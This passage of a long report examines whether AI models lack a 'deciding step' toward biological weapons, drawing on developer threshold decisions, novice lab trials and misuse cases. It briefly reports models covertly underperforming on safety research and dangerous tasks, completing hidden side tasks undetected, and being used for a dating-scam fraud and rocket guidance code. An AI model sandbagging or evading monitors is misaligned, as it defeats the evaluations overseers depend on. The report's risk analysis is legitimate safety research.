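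Anthropic therefore relied mainly on people's judgements of the model. Experts scored its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). The biologists' median score was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any Claude model a 4.

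Anthropic also repeated the crop exercise, this time with five teams. The two specialist teams scored slightly higher overall than the three generalist teams, but graders could not reliably tell their work apart. The best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Anthropic and the firm that ran the exercise agreed that generalists with the model "largely overcome the expertise gap" in this scenario, although specialists still noticed technical details that the model missed.

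That finding fits poorly with the claim that the model does not replace rare experts. Anthropic can reply that planning a defence for a crop is narrower than developing a weapon from start to finish, and that most of the generalists' advantage may have come from the model recombining published knowledge well. But if specialists and generalists do about equally well with the model, whatever the model lacks must be something that the specialists also failed to add in 16 hours or that the exercise did not measure.

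The September card names four weaknesses that Anthropic considers disqualifying:

- The model rarely produced ideas that reviewers found new, and tended to return to the same design however people prompted it.
- It showed poor strategic judgement. It accepted the user's framing, played down obstacles until challenged, and missed how errors add up over a long project.
- It sometimes misreported what published research had found.
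- It gave estimates without saying how uncertain they were, and made plans that ignored stated limits on staff or space.

Better prompts and surrounding software reduced some of these problems, but the gaps in ideas and knowledge remained "even with persistent effort". Anthropic also cautioned that the red team had used an earlier version of the model with its safeguards removed, and that this version may have shown the weaknesses more strongly than the final one.

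The next release came on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as, once again, a single model with different safeguards, and the company again decided that the model did not cross CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes test results from the model's system card. Graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce teams' submissions without the model, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. In two scenarios, 13 of 16 and 14 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how new its ideas were.

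| Model | Date in 2026 | Main weaknesses behind the CB-2 decision |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | June | Few new ideas, poor recovery from serious errors |
| Opus 5 | July | Weaker than Mythos 5 on long projects because of excessive checking |
| Mythos 5.1 | September | Few new ideas, poor strategy, misreported research, poorly judged estimates and plans |
| Mythos 5.2 | November | Poor judgement of what is new and which details matter |

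Over these months, the step that models were said to lack became harder to test. A grader can check whether a model predicted a measurement correctly, but "strategic judgement" has no set of correct answers to grade against. It's also less clear that every route to a novel weapon would require good judgement from the model, since its users may be able to supply it themselves.

### Objections from outside

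Outside reviewers of the published evidence on Mythos 5.1 agreed that it probably does not cross CB-2, but objected mainly that this conclusion depends too much on a few people's opinions. They estimated that fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the most important assessments, and only three rated the model's help with chemistry. If one of those three had scored it differently, the overall results would have changed noticeably.

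The reviewers also doubted that human-run tests can keep pace with model releases, since such tests take weeks to organise and developers now release models every month or two. They could find no new automated test for CB-2 since late May, and urged Anthropic to build new ones aimed at the remaining bottlenecks. They criticised the lack of any outside assessment of the chemical and biological evidence, although Anthropic had arranged outside testing for other risks.

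The reviewers also objected to the elicitation, because a model with more resources might have scored higher. In the RNA task, people had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use and about a million tokens, the small units of text that models read and write. The reviewers estimated that the people's resources cost two to ten times as much as the model's.

The November exercises were larger, with 16 participants in each scenario. This partly addresses the complaint about sample size, but the results still depend on graders' judgement.

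Mowshowitz agrees with the November decision too, but asks what result would have changed it. Anthropic reports a feasibility score of at most 3 out of 10 without saying whether a 5 or an 8 would have crossed the threshold. Without a stated cutoff, each new model can be a little better than the last and still be judged below the threshold. A developer could fix this by writing down the cutoff before the test, as medical researchers do when they register a trial.

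A more basic problem is that a model can make novel weapons more likely without crossing CB-2. Anthropic said in June that Mythos 5 could probably improve an expert team's chances of success. A model can raise the risk this way without replacing any of the team's experts.

In its August Risk Report, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic multiplies three probabilities for each threat actor: a 1–10% chance that the actor makes an attempt, a 1–10% chance that the attempt succeeds, and a 5–20% chance per decade that someone then uses the weapon, deliberately or by accident. For one actor who makes a single attempt, the product ranges from 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 500. Anthropic's overall range of about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade is ten times higher, which would be consistent with roughly ten such actors.

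Mowshowitz objects that the chance of success ought to depend on how much AI helps. If a model doubled that chance from 5% to 10%, the product would double too, whether or not the model could stand in for a world-leading specialist. Mowshowitz also points out that just one or two gaps in specific knowledge may hold a group back, and a single answer could fill them. The model's poor strategic judgement would then matter little, because the group would not be asking it for strategy.

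### Meta's test of what a model uniquely enables

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, published in February 2025, reserved its highest risk level for a model that would "uniquely enable" at least one scenario that could end in catastrophe, if Meta could not reduce that risk. Meta would then stop development. A model that gave significant uplift towards a scenario without enabling it fell into the level below, and Meta would not release it until safeguards had lowered the risk.

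Suppose a threat actor can use either the model or a hired specialist to perform the deciding step. A bottleneck argument fails, because one of them will perform the step. Under Meta's test, however, the model stays below the highest level, because the specialist's availability means that the model doesn't *uniquely* enable the scenario.

Meta asks whether its model uniquely enables a harm, which makes sense for a company deciding how much danger its own release would add. If everybody can already do something, one more way of doing it changes little. But the answer cannot show that the harm is unlikely. If two companies release equally capable models in the same week, neither model uniquely enables anything, although the two releases together may have made a new kind of attack possible.

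The test also depends on what a developer counts as an existing alternative. A specialist who would charge millions and probably refuse is an alternative in theory, but for most threat actors, a model that does the same work for $20 a month would be the only practical option. Meta's lower level partly covers this case, since such a model would give significant uplift.

Even a "no" on this test would not be a bottleneck argument, because other routes may not include the part of a route that Meta examines.

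### DeepMind's case from missing abilities

Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro concerns scheming, the covert pursuit of aims the developer did not intend. DeepMind built five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, the two abilities it considers necessary for severe harm from scheming. It argued that a model that fails these tests is almost certainly unable to cause such harm in real use.

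The case's premise that the missing step is necessary is stronger than Anthropic's, because covert action requires stealth by definition. Nearly all the doubt is therefore about the tests. They must be easier than real scheming, so that a model capable of scheming in practice would pass them. The model must also have any help in the tests that it will have in use, and the outside reworking of the case left this point open.

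The developer's argument requires the model to lack only one of the two abilities, so it can still hold if one set of tests produces a surprise. But this gives less protection than it seems to if the abilities improve together, as they might when better general reasoning helps with both.

Anthropic makes a related argument in its August assessment of misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developer's intentions. It opens by claiming that such models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic lists the possibility that this is wrong among the assessment's limitations and, Mowshowitz reports, admits that many of its other claims would then fail. A month later, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as among the most capable models it had tested at completing hidden side tasks without detection, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.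 It kept its overall risk rating at "low", though the rating had been "very low" in July.

### From "failed" to "cannot"

In all these arguments, developers infer that a model cannot perform the deciding step because it failed to do so in tests. Barnett and Thiergart warned in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (December 2024) that tests can establish only a lower bound on a model's ability, since someone else might get better results from the same model.

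Even under fixed conditions, a run of failures leaves room for a substantial chance of success. Suppose a model attempts a task n times, each attempt is independent and has the same chance p of succeeding, and all of them fail. The probability of that result is:

P(no successes) = (1 − p)ⁿ

To find the largest value of p that is still reasonably compatible with the failures, statisticians often set this probability to 5% and solve for p:

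p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails the step 60 times in a row, the 95% upper bound on its chance of success is 4.9%. If the true chance were higher than that, 60 straight failures would happen less than one time in twenty. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a quick approximation of the bound, in this case 5%.

| Independent attempts, all failures | 95% upper bound on the chance of success |
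|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The first row matches the size of Anthropic's June trial, in which every plan from the five teams had a critical gap. That result alone is compatible with a success rate anywhere from zero to nearly one in two. Even that range may be too narrow, because all five teams made the same central choice, which suggests that their attempts weren't fully independent. Anthropic therefore needed other grounds for its conclusion, and it had some, including reviewers' accounts of what went wrong.

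A 4.9% chance per attempt is also much less reassuring if an attacker can try often. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be about 99%. But the attacker would have to recognise which attempt had succeeded. Anthropic's experts found that people who knew how to challenge Mythos 5.1 caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. Repeated attempts may therefore help an expert team a great deal, while a novice may be unable to tell a good answer from the bad ones.

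The bound applies only to the version of the model tested, with the tools, instructions, time limits and users in that test. In a second version of Anthropic's RNA task, for example, each model received reports and scores from eight earlier attempts by an older model, 24 hours instead of two, and twice as many tokens. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure, which no number of failures in the two-hour version could have ruled out.

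Testers also have to assume that the model is trying, because a model that holds back on dangerous tasks will look less capable on the tests that an inability argument uses. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its GPT-6 Astra model had done worse work on some safety research without saying so. Anthropic saw a milder case in September, when the version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards refused or underperformed on a small fraction of potentially harmful biology tasks. Anthropic believes that this did not significantly affect its conclusions.

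A failure is more informative when testers understand its cause and when it persists as they change the prompts, tools and people. In June, reviewers listed invented citations among the consistent faults of Mythos 5, and Anthropic expected better prompting and software to help. By September it reported that Mythos 5.1 almost never invented them, so an argument that depended on that fault would have lasted three months. The shortage of new ideas has lasted longer, since reviewers found it in both models and persistent effort did not remove it.

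Even so, in most of the trials behind these judgements, people wrote plans, which graders scored. The graders could find gaps in a plan, but could not tell whether someone working in a laboratory would have noticed and filled them.

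## Does lack of laboratory skill stop novices?

Many people who doubt that language models add much biological risk accept that a model can give a novice a good plan. They argue that the bottleneck is hands-on laboratory work, because a novice who has hardly done any lacks the tacit knowledge to carry out the plan. Researchers have begun to test this claim directly by putting novices in a laboratory and counting how many succeed.

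### The case from past weapons programmes

The most detailed argument that lack of laboratory skill is a barrier draws on the history of state and terrorist weapons programmes. *Barriers to Bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2015) argues that biological weapons are difficult, slow and expensive to develop, and that results have rarely matched the investment. The Soviet Union spent about $35 billion over some sixty years, yet its work on a new generation of weapons never got past the exploratory stage. The United States spent about $700 million over 27 years and produced a small arsenal. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $10 million over six years and failed at every stage.

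These programmes had money, equipment and scientific papers. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who interviewed former weapons scientists in three countries, concludes that the programmes were short of tacit knowledge. People lose this know-how when they stop practising, and published methods leave much of it out, partly because scientists don't notice everything they do. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's earlier article, *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012), argues that secrecy makes the problem worse because people in a covert programme cannot share knowledge freely.

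A language model could help with some kinds of tacit knowledge more than others. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, an October 2026 essay from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, use a division that earlier researchers proposed:

- Weak tacit knowledge is judgement that an expert could put into words but usually hasn't.
- Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily skill, such as a steady hand or a feel for how hard to press.
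- Communal tacit knowledge belongs to a team whose members each know only a part of it.

A model can plausibly supply a lot of weak tacit knowledge, since it has learned from more written laboratory advice than any scientist could read. It can't practise for its user, so the user still needs time in the laboratory to gain somatic knowledge. Someone who works alone with a model also lacks a team, unless the model can fill that role.

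Most of the historical evidence concerns communal knowledge. Iraq's programme involved about a hundred people and the Soviet one thousands, and many of their problems arose in getting specialists to work together. This is weak evidence about whether one person can learn a standard laboratory procedure. The Soviet and American programmes did produce weapons, so the history shows that the work is possible but takes a lot of resources. None of these programmes had a language model to consult, so their history can't show how much one would help.

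### The Active Site trial

Active Site, an American non-profit that measures what AI systems can do in biology, ran the largest test of the barrier so far. From June to August 2025, it gave 153 novices eight weeks of access to a fully equipped laboratory. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

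The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 could use the internet but no language models. There was reason to expect a large effect, because one of the models, OpenAI's o3, had outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions about solving laboratory problems in their own specialities.

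Participants worked alone on five tasks, in up to 39 sessions of four hours each. Three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus) stood in for the main laboratory stages of building a virus. The other two were a warm-up in measuring small amounts of liquid and a closing measurement task. The researchers set a goal for each task but gave no method, so participants had to work out the steps and choose the supplies themselves. They could make as many attempts as they liked, but could not message anyone for help or study the tasks at home. Assessors who did not know which group a sample came from decided whether it passed.

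| Task | Models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| DNA assembly (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Closing measurement | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

Before the trial began, the researchers chose success at all three core tasks as the main outcome. The group with models did slightly worse on that measure.

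The gap in the models' favour was largest in cell culture. If models made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% cutoff for statistical significance. Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of those with models succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without, a difference that meets the cutoff. People with models also succeeded about six days sooner on average. But the researchers compared several tasks, and each added comparison makes it more likely that at least one will look significant by chance.

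Success rates don't show how far the unsuccessful participants got, so Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of these steps, the completion rate was higher in the group with models. The researchers estimated the probability that models helped people get further at 81% to 96%, depending on the task. The count of 21 is weaker evidence than it looks, because participants had to complete the earlier steps to reach the later ones, so a group that got ahead at the start would tend to stay ahead.

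Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that people with a model succeed about 1.4 times as often on a typical task of this kind as people without one. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so access to a model could plausibly do anything from moderately lowering the success rate to more than doubling it. For the core sequence as a whole, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

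### Why nine successes settle so little

The group with models had four successes and the other group had five, so two more successes in the group with models would have reversed the order. Hong and colleagues put the success rate with models at 0.79 times the rate in the other group, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This result is compatible with the models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

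The researchers chose the size of the trial assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the group with models would finish the core tasks. Far fewer people finished, so the trial could detect only a very large effect.

If models doubled the odds of success, the internet group's rate of 6.6% would rise to about 12.3% with a model. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial of this size would detect such an effect only 36% of the time. If models tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the trial would still miss the effect about one time in four. To detect a doubling of the odds four times out of five, a new trial would need more than 300 people in each group.

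The trial is therefore some evidence that mid-2025 models did not help novices enormously, but very little evidence against a doubling of the odds of success.

A finding of no uplift would not establish a bottleneck either, because the inability premise requires novices to fail, and nine of these novices succeeded, five of them without any model. If 20 similar people independently tried the same tasks, each with a 5.9% chance of success, there would be about a 70% chance that at least one would succeed.

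The same people also tended to succeed at several tasks. If success at each core task were independent of the others, about 1% of the internet group would have completed all three (0.55 × 0.18 × 0.12). The actual rate was 6.6%. Participants had to pass cell culture before attempting virus production, but that rule alone would raise the expected rate only to about 2%. The rest of the difference may be luck, but a few participants were probably good at most of the work. A threat actor who persisted for months might be more like those few than like the average participant.

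The trial was easier than a real project in some ways, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and did not ask anyone to join the stages together. Hong and colleagues therefore caution against concluding that participants could have set up a laboratory or completed a whole project by themselves. The trial was also harder in other ways, because participants had only 156 hours, about four weeks of full-time work, and nobody to ask for advice.

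The result surprised most people who had tried to predict it. Before it was known, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 forecasters with strong track records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median prediction was that 12% of novices would complete the core tasks without models and 27% with them. The virologists knew the laboratory work best, but their predictions were the furthest off, at 30% and 40%.

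Of the 65 people who answered a second survey after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. So most of them treated the trial as modest evidence about risk, which seems right for a result based on nine successes.

### Clumsy hands or bad advice?

The low success rate in DNA assembly first looked like a failure of hands-on skill. Participants had to choose among the supplied materials and decide how to combine them, which they could do entirely at a computer. Then they had to carry out the work. In the group with models, 60 people requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of those requests as correct. Only 12 of the 56 people succeeded. If all 56 knew what to do and 44 still failed, most failures must have happened at the hands-on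 stage.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, came to a different conclusion in November 2026. Their team, from SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, studied the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. Many people whom the original analysis counted as correct had requested a mix of right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination, four used the right materials with the wrong method, and only 29 had a plan that could have worked.

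| Group with models | Original count | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Had a workable plan | 56 | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate among those with a workable plan | 21% | 41% |

Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 were therefore following a plan that would have failed no matter who carried it out, which leaves at most 17 who failed with a workable plan.

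Much of the problem came from the models, which often gave wrong advice about this choice. Hong and colleagues had noticed part of it themselves. People with models made their first requests sooner than people without them, but were no more likely to request the right materials.

Rodriguez and colleagues say only that the success rate at the hands-on stage could be "as high as 41%", and the true figure may well be lower. The 29 people with workable plans were not a random sample of the 60, and someone careful enough to get a good plan out of an unreliable model may also be more careful in the laboratory. If the other 31 had received workable plans and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 of the 60 would have succeeded. If they had succeeded half as often, the total would have been about 18, or 30%.

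Counting only the last attempt could also make the hands-on rate look too high. Suppose a participant started with a workable plan, spoiled the work through poor technique, concluded that the plan was wrong and switched to a worse one. The reanalysis would count this as a planning failure, although the original problem was lack of skill.

The internet group succeeded at the same task about as often as the group with the models, 18% against 16%, so these figures also don't show that the models left people worse off. The internet group may have had just as much trouble finding a workable plan.

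The cause of the failures matters because it affects how long the barrier will last. Novices need practice to become less clumsy, but a better model can eliminate bad advice even if their skills stay the same. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that set participants back most. They also found that these models handle badly worded questions, which novices are likely to ask, much better. The researchers suggest that a new trial could find greater uplift.

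By a rough calculation, better advice might have doubled the pass rate for DNA assembly. If all 60 people who requested materials had received a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 32% of the whole group of 77 would have passed, compared with the actual 16%. Most participants would still have failed, either because of poor technique or because they never requested materials.

### Smaller trials and computer tasks

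A trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, also suggests some uplift, but it was very small. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to carry out a common three-day procedure. Five had only the internet, and five also had OpenAI's model o1. One of the five without the model succeeded at the first attempt, compared with three of the five with it. After a second attempt the totals were two and four. (The paper gives three for the group without the model, but its own counts add up to two.)

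If the model made no difference, a first-attempt result at least this favourable to the model would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so the successes were not entirely the participants' own.

The researchers' observations are more informative than these counts. Early sessions used a version of ChatGPT that handled speech and video. It often gave instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. Switching to o1 seemed to solve this problem, but o1's answers were so long that reading them slowed people down. Romero-Severson and colleagues doubt that such trials will ever be large enough for formal statistical tests, so they recommend that future studies concentrate on how a model helps or hinders at each stage.

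Models have given novices much more help with tasks on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and programming tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four question sets where the two were compared, although the experts had no models and only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

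The blog post *Novice Uplift?* puts the scores behind the fourfold figure at about 5% without models and 17% with them, so even novices with models got most answers wrong. The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help, which suggests that the novices were not using them as well as they could have. The same may be true of the Active Site trial, where 40% of the group with models never uploaded an image for a model to examine. But heavier users of the models in that trial did no better at cell culture, so more use alone might not have helped.

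The two studies used many of the same models, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, so model differences are unlikely to explain why the uplift was about fourfold on a computer and perhaps 1.4-fold in the laboratory. The ratios are not strictly comparable because the participants, tasks and scoring differed. Still, the gap is in the direction one would expect if novices in a laboratory lack something besides information.

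Part of what novices lack is probably somatic knowledge. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show a movement that is hard to describe in words. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models became somewhat less confident in them, while participants without models became more convinced that a model would have helped.

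### How quickly can a novice learn?

Both sides of the debate accept that tacit knowledge exists, but they disagree about how long a novice needs to acquire enough of it. Jia and colleagues estimate the time for different skills, drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience:

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a whole procedure correctly | Weeks to months |
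| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

They argue that speaking of a single "tacit knowledge barrier" combines easy skills with hard ones, which makes the barrier look higher than it is. They accept that expert judgement takes years to acquire, but say the simplest route to misuse requires only basic skills. If they are right, expert judgement is not a necessary step, and a bottleneck argument cannot rest on it.

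Jia and colleagues argue that basic laboratory skills are within reach. They point out that US institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects in 2022, and that some 7,500 students, including school pupils, enter an international biological engineering competition each year. But most of these people had teachers, and a degree takes years. The figures are evidence that many people can learn laboratory skills, but they don't measure how quickly someone can learn them alone.

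The Active Site trial is better evidence on that point. At first, participants did so badly at measuring liquids that on the second day the researchers relaxed the standard for moving on to other tasks. By the end, about four in five had met the original standard. More than half of the internet group also passed cell culture, which the researchers had expected to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. But fewer than one in five in either group passed DNA assembly or virus production.

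These results fit the estimates from Jia and colleagues fairly well. Most participants learned the manual techniques within weeks, but most did not complete the longer procedures in the time available. The trial cannot show whether another two months would have helped many more participants succeed or only a few.

In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera argues that biologists learn their trade much as plumbers and surgeons do, by failing repeatedly while supervised by someone experienced. Each step of a project requires dozens of small judgements, and a mistake in one can upset the others. Someone working alone may not realise that anything has gone wrong, or may spend weeks on a failure without finding its cause. Olvera's example is Aum Shinrikyo, which had plenty of money and trained specialists but no experience with the particular steps it was attempting.

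A reader who has worked with DNA replied that the essay slightly exaggerates how delicate most of this work is, and that basic coordination and a first-year student's knowledge help a great deal. The reader also thought the cult was unusually incompetent. If so, its failure is weak evidence of how another group would do.

Jia and colleagues are mostly thinking of the skills near the top of their table, while Olvera is mostly thinking of those near the bottom, so both could be right about how long the skills they describe take to learn. The main question is whether a novice could cause serious harm without expert judgement and, if not, whether a model could supply that judgement.

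Models still make many poor decisions about what to do next in a laboratory. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested AI agents by giving them the records of real projects up to a decision point and asking for the next step. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, each meeting about 41% of the scoring criteria. The test had only 20 tasks, and the criteria reflected what the laboratory had decided, so a sensible alternative could have scored badly.

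The models often had the knowledge they needed, since they could use it after a one-sentence hint. An experienced scientist might give such a hint without thinking about it, but a novice would probably not know what to say. The same model may therefore show better judgement when an expert uses it than when a beginner does.

Working scientists also seem to find AI less useful in the laboratory than elsewhere. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it with experiments. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, still counts limited tacit knowledge and experimental skill as significant barriers for non-experts, but calls the evidence on uplift in laboratory tasks mixed.

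A larger trial with current models would help resolve the dispute. One of the Active Site trial's senior authors, writing for the evaluation group METR (2026), proposes running such trials about every six months. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to prepare and run. Developers released four new frontier models while it was under way, so it fell behind new releases, as Anthropic's smaller trials did.

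The people Parry and colleagues surveyed expected slow change. Their median forecast was that 7% of the group with models would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They made these forecasts months before the reanalysis suggested that bad advice, which newer models give less often, had caused many of the failures. When asked to suppose that 25% succeeded with models and 5% without, they raised their median estimate of the chance of a large outbreak from 0.3% to 0.7%.

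These trials also leave out people who already have some training. A mid-2026 literature survey found 11 trials that measured how much AI helps people with biology. Only the Los Alamos and Active Site trials took place in a laboratory, and both tested novices. The trials with experienced biologists tested planning and prediction on paper. A trained biologist already has many of the skills the novices lacked and would need much less help from a model.

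## Can other people, laboratory services or robots perform the step?

A language model can't physically do laboratory work, but it may not need to if other people can, just as a professor who hasn't used a pipette in ten years can rely on others in the laboratory to run experiments. When somebody capable takes part, the model's physical inability is little evidence about whether the work will happen. The barrier then depends on what the actor can do, whom they know and what they can pay for.

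The Active Site trial did not allow its novices such help, but a threat actor outside a trial might look for it in four places.

| Who or what does the laboratory work | What the model must still contribute | What could still stop the work |
|---|---|---|
| A user who already has the skill | Whatever the user lacks, such as data analysis or software | Refusal by the model, monitoring by its provider, oversight at the user's workplace |
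| A recruited or deceived helper | Instructions the helper can follow, and a way to check the results | Refusal, a report to the authorities, mistakes by someone who doesn't know the aim |
| A commercial laboratory service | An order the service can carry out, and an interpretation of the results | Price, checks on customers and orders, a limited range of services |
| An automated laboratory | Experiments in a form that machines can run, and decisions about what to try next | Cost, the narrow range of work robots can do, errors that nobody notices |

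### Users who already have the skill

Skilled users need a model only for the parts of the work they find slow or difficult, and most of those parts are desk work. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's use. The scientists followed up on about a third of the model's answers, and more often when a request required more expertise.

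Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support the development of biological weapons. Two cases concerned changes that could make viruses more dangerous, one how another group of viruses escapes immune defences, and two toxins. Four of the five had some connection to a state institution or programme.

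Claude's inability to do physical lab work was not an obstacle in any of these cases, because the users were working scientists. One probably had physical access to the viruses in question, and another's grant application described access to high-containment facilities.

Claude's contribution varied widely. In one case, Anthropic's filters blocked requests for help with a grant application, although Claude later helped edit other documents from the same research. Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with two of Anthropic's weaker models over several weeks, and the company judged their help mainly clerical. In about an hour, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application for a third user, including the central hypothesis and statistical plans.

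The two toxin projects went ahead largely unhindered. Anthropic had designed its filters to keep novices from making known weapons, but the people on these projects were trained researchers working on new molecules, largely with medical aims. Like a bottleneck argument, the safeguards reflected an assumption about who the attacker would be.

The cases are weak evidence about what the scientists intended. Anthropic writes that it does not claim they meant harm, and that the same research could lead to vaccines or medicines. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, quotes Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, who says that nobody can determine from the cases whether the research was connected to a state weapons programme. Armed forces also study diseases that threaten their own troops, so a military connection does not prove that the scientists intended harm.

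Some of the researchers concealed who or where they were in order to use Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Koblentz points out that this could be a sign of a secret programme, or the scientists may have wanted the best tools for their careers. To tell which, Koblentz would look at a researcher's publications, institution and funding, and at other evidence that the country has a weapons programme. An AI company sees little of this. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* also quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, as saying that users rarely announce a plan to kill people.

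The five cases also can't be used to estimate how common such research is, because Anthropic chose them as notable examples. In 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The cases do show that people with laboratories and training want and use these models, and a bottleneck argument that rests on laboratory skill does not apply to such people.

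The same report contains a case from outside biology in which the users had the hardware and the model supplied the missing skill. A group in northern Yemen used Claude in place of human software engineers to write guidance software for rockets. The group test-fired one, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Claude's inability to build a rocket offered no protection, because the group could build one itself.

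### Recruited and deceived helpers

A user without the skill might find someone who has it. The clearest recent example is a fraud that Anthropic describes. A Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps where Claude used thousands of invented identities to chat with people who believed they had met a real person. Claude could not appear on a live video call, so the studio recruited gig workers to take the calls and follow users on social media. The apps had roughly one real person for every three AI personas. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude sent about 2.4 million messages and the personas talked to at least 25,000 people.

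Before this happened, someone could have argued that a chatbot can't run a convincing dating scam because a victim will eventually ask for a video call. The chatbot couldn't make that call, but the conclusion would still have been wrong, because the studio could pay people by the call, and a modest amount of human work was enough to keep a very large amount of automated work going.

Finding someone to help with laboratory work is harder than finding someone to take a video call. The work requires training, can take months, and gives the helper many chances to ask what it is for.

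Some helpers never learn what their work is for. Anthropic notes that Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation, employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive work. But Biopreparat was a state body that could control what its staff knew, and a small group would have trouble doing the same. Deception also makes the work harder, because a helper who doesn't know the aim can't point out that a result is useless for it. This kind of secrecy seems to have slowed past weapons programmes.

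With helpers who do know the aim, much depends on how many of them would go to the police. Suppose that each person an actor approaches has a 1% chance of agreeing and a 5% chance of reporting the request, and otherwise refuses and does nothing. If the actor keeps asking until one or the other happens, the chance of finding a helper first is:

P(helper before report) = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.05) ≈ 17%

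If only 1% of people reported such requests, the chance would rise to 50%, even though 98% would still refuse without reporting the request. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate why a high refusal rate alone is a weak barrier when an actor can keep asking. The real figures depend on how people respond, so no test of a model can provide them.

### Commercial laboratories

Contract laboratories carry out experiments for paying customers, who do not need bench skills or a laboratory of their own. The model would still have to help its user turn an aim into orders that a service can fulfil, and then interpret the data. An order based on bad advice, like many of the orders in the Active Site trial, fails even if the technicians are skilled.

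Some customers will find the service too expensive, and others may want something that no company sells. Companies may also ask customers who they are and what the work is for. A company has more reason to ask than an individual helper, because it keeps records, has a reputation to lose and may be legally liable.

How well these checks work varies by company and country. In the United States, Gounder sees gaps in the federal rules for risky research and in the screening of DNA orders, in which manufacturers look for worrying sequences or customers.

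### Laboratories that a model can direct

In an automated laboratory, robots do much of the handling. A bottleneck argument then depends on whether the model can design experiments, interpret the results and choose what to do next, rather than on manual skill.

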